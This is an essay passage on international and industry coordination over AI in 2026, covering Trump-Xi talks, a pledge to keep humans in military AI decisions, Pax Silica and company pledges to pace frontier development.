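Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen on 19 November. They expect to meet again in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. In September they agreed to set up a channel for AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The White House expected the two sides to meet for the dialogue by November, Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI, so the dialogue's name does not mean that the two governments are negotiating over superintelligence in MIRI's sense.

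Bessent said Trump and Xi also agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This goes further than the November 2024 agreement between Xi and President Biden that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. But Bessent described the new promise loosely, speaking first of "any military decisions" and then of "major military actions", which could leave out a single drone strike. The Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports Xi's call for AI to remain under human control, without mentioning weapons.

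Nobody can currently verify this promise. An army would be extremely reluctant to show a rival the software that controls whether a weapon fires, so Coe and Vaynman's trade-off is about as severe as it can be. The two governments may still keep the promise because neither wants a machine to start a war by mistake.

The meeting did not limit what either country may develop. On the same day, Trump told other Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed global AI rules, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Three days earlier, his administration had issued the rule on remote access to chips. Bessent said American laboratories needed to keep their lead as a defence against dangerous Chinese models. Trump told Xi they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge of things", but that assurance does not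 cover their successors. A new American president left the 2015 Iran agreement after three years.

Other countries are aligning with either the United States or China. The United States and its partners have a network of government institutes that test models, whose first members were ten countries and the EU. In December 2025 the United States launched Pax Silica, a partnership on the supply of chips and minerals that includes Japan and South Korea. China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, to be based in Shanghai, in July 2025. Pax Silica includes some of the countries that a suppliers' group for AI would need, but its purpose is to secure supplies, and members don't have to show that their own AI development is safe.

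### Pressure among companies

Competition between companies creates a similar problem on a smaller scale, because a developer that slows down alone loses customers to the others. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and then cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match this, and Elon Musk, who founded xAI, endorsed Amodei's argument. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

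The matching pledge is a small example of peer pressure, since it would have been awkward for OpenAI to refuse what its main rival had just accepted. It is also the cheapest of the three steps, because evaluators can tell outsiders what a company is doing without making it give up any sales. Coordinating the pace would cost money, and American companies that agreed to slow their releases could face antitrust lawsuits unless the government approved. The White House Accord, which several of the same companies signed later that month, sets no limit on pace, and none of these pledges binds Moonshot or Alibaba.

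### Is this peer pressure yet?

The closest parallel with the nuclear case is American pressure on countries that need American chips. Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates depend on these chips somewhat as South Korea and Taiwan depended on American protection, so Washington can set conditions. So far it has used this power mainly to keep chips from China rather than to limit what the buyers themselves build.

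Neither of the two leading powers depends on the other in this way, and neither has accepted a limit that it would be punished for breaking. But if Coe is right about the superpowers, rivals can work together against the spread of a weapon long before they limit their own arsenals. The United States and China both have reason to keep the most dangerous hacking and biological abilities away from criminals and terrorists. Their first real agreement could be to stop their own developers from publishing the weights of models that have those abilities. China would have to restrain companies whose open models win it customers abroad, and the United States would have to share evidence about a model's dangers that it might prefer to keep secret.
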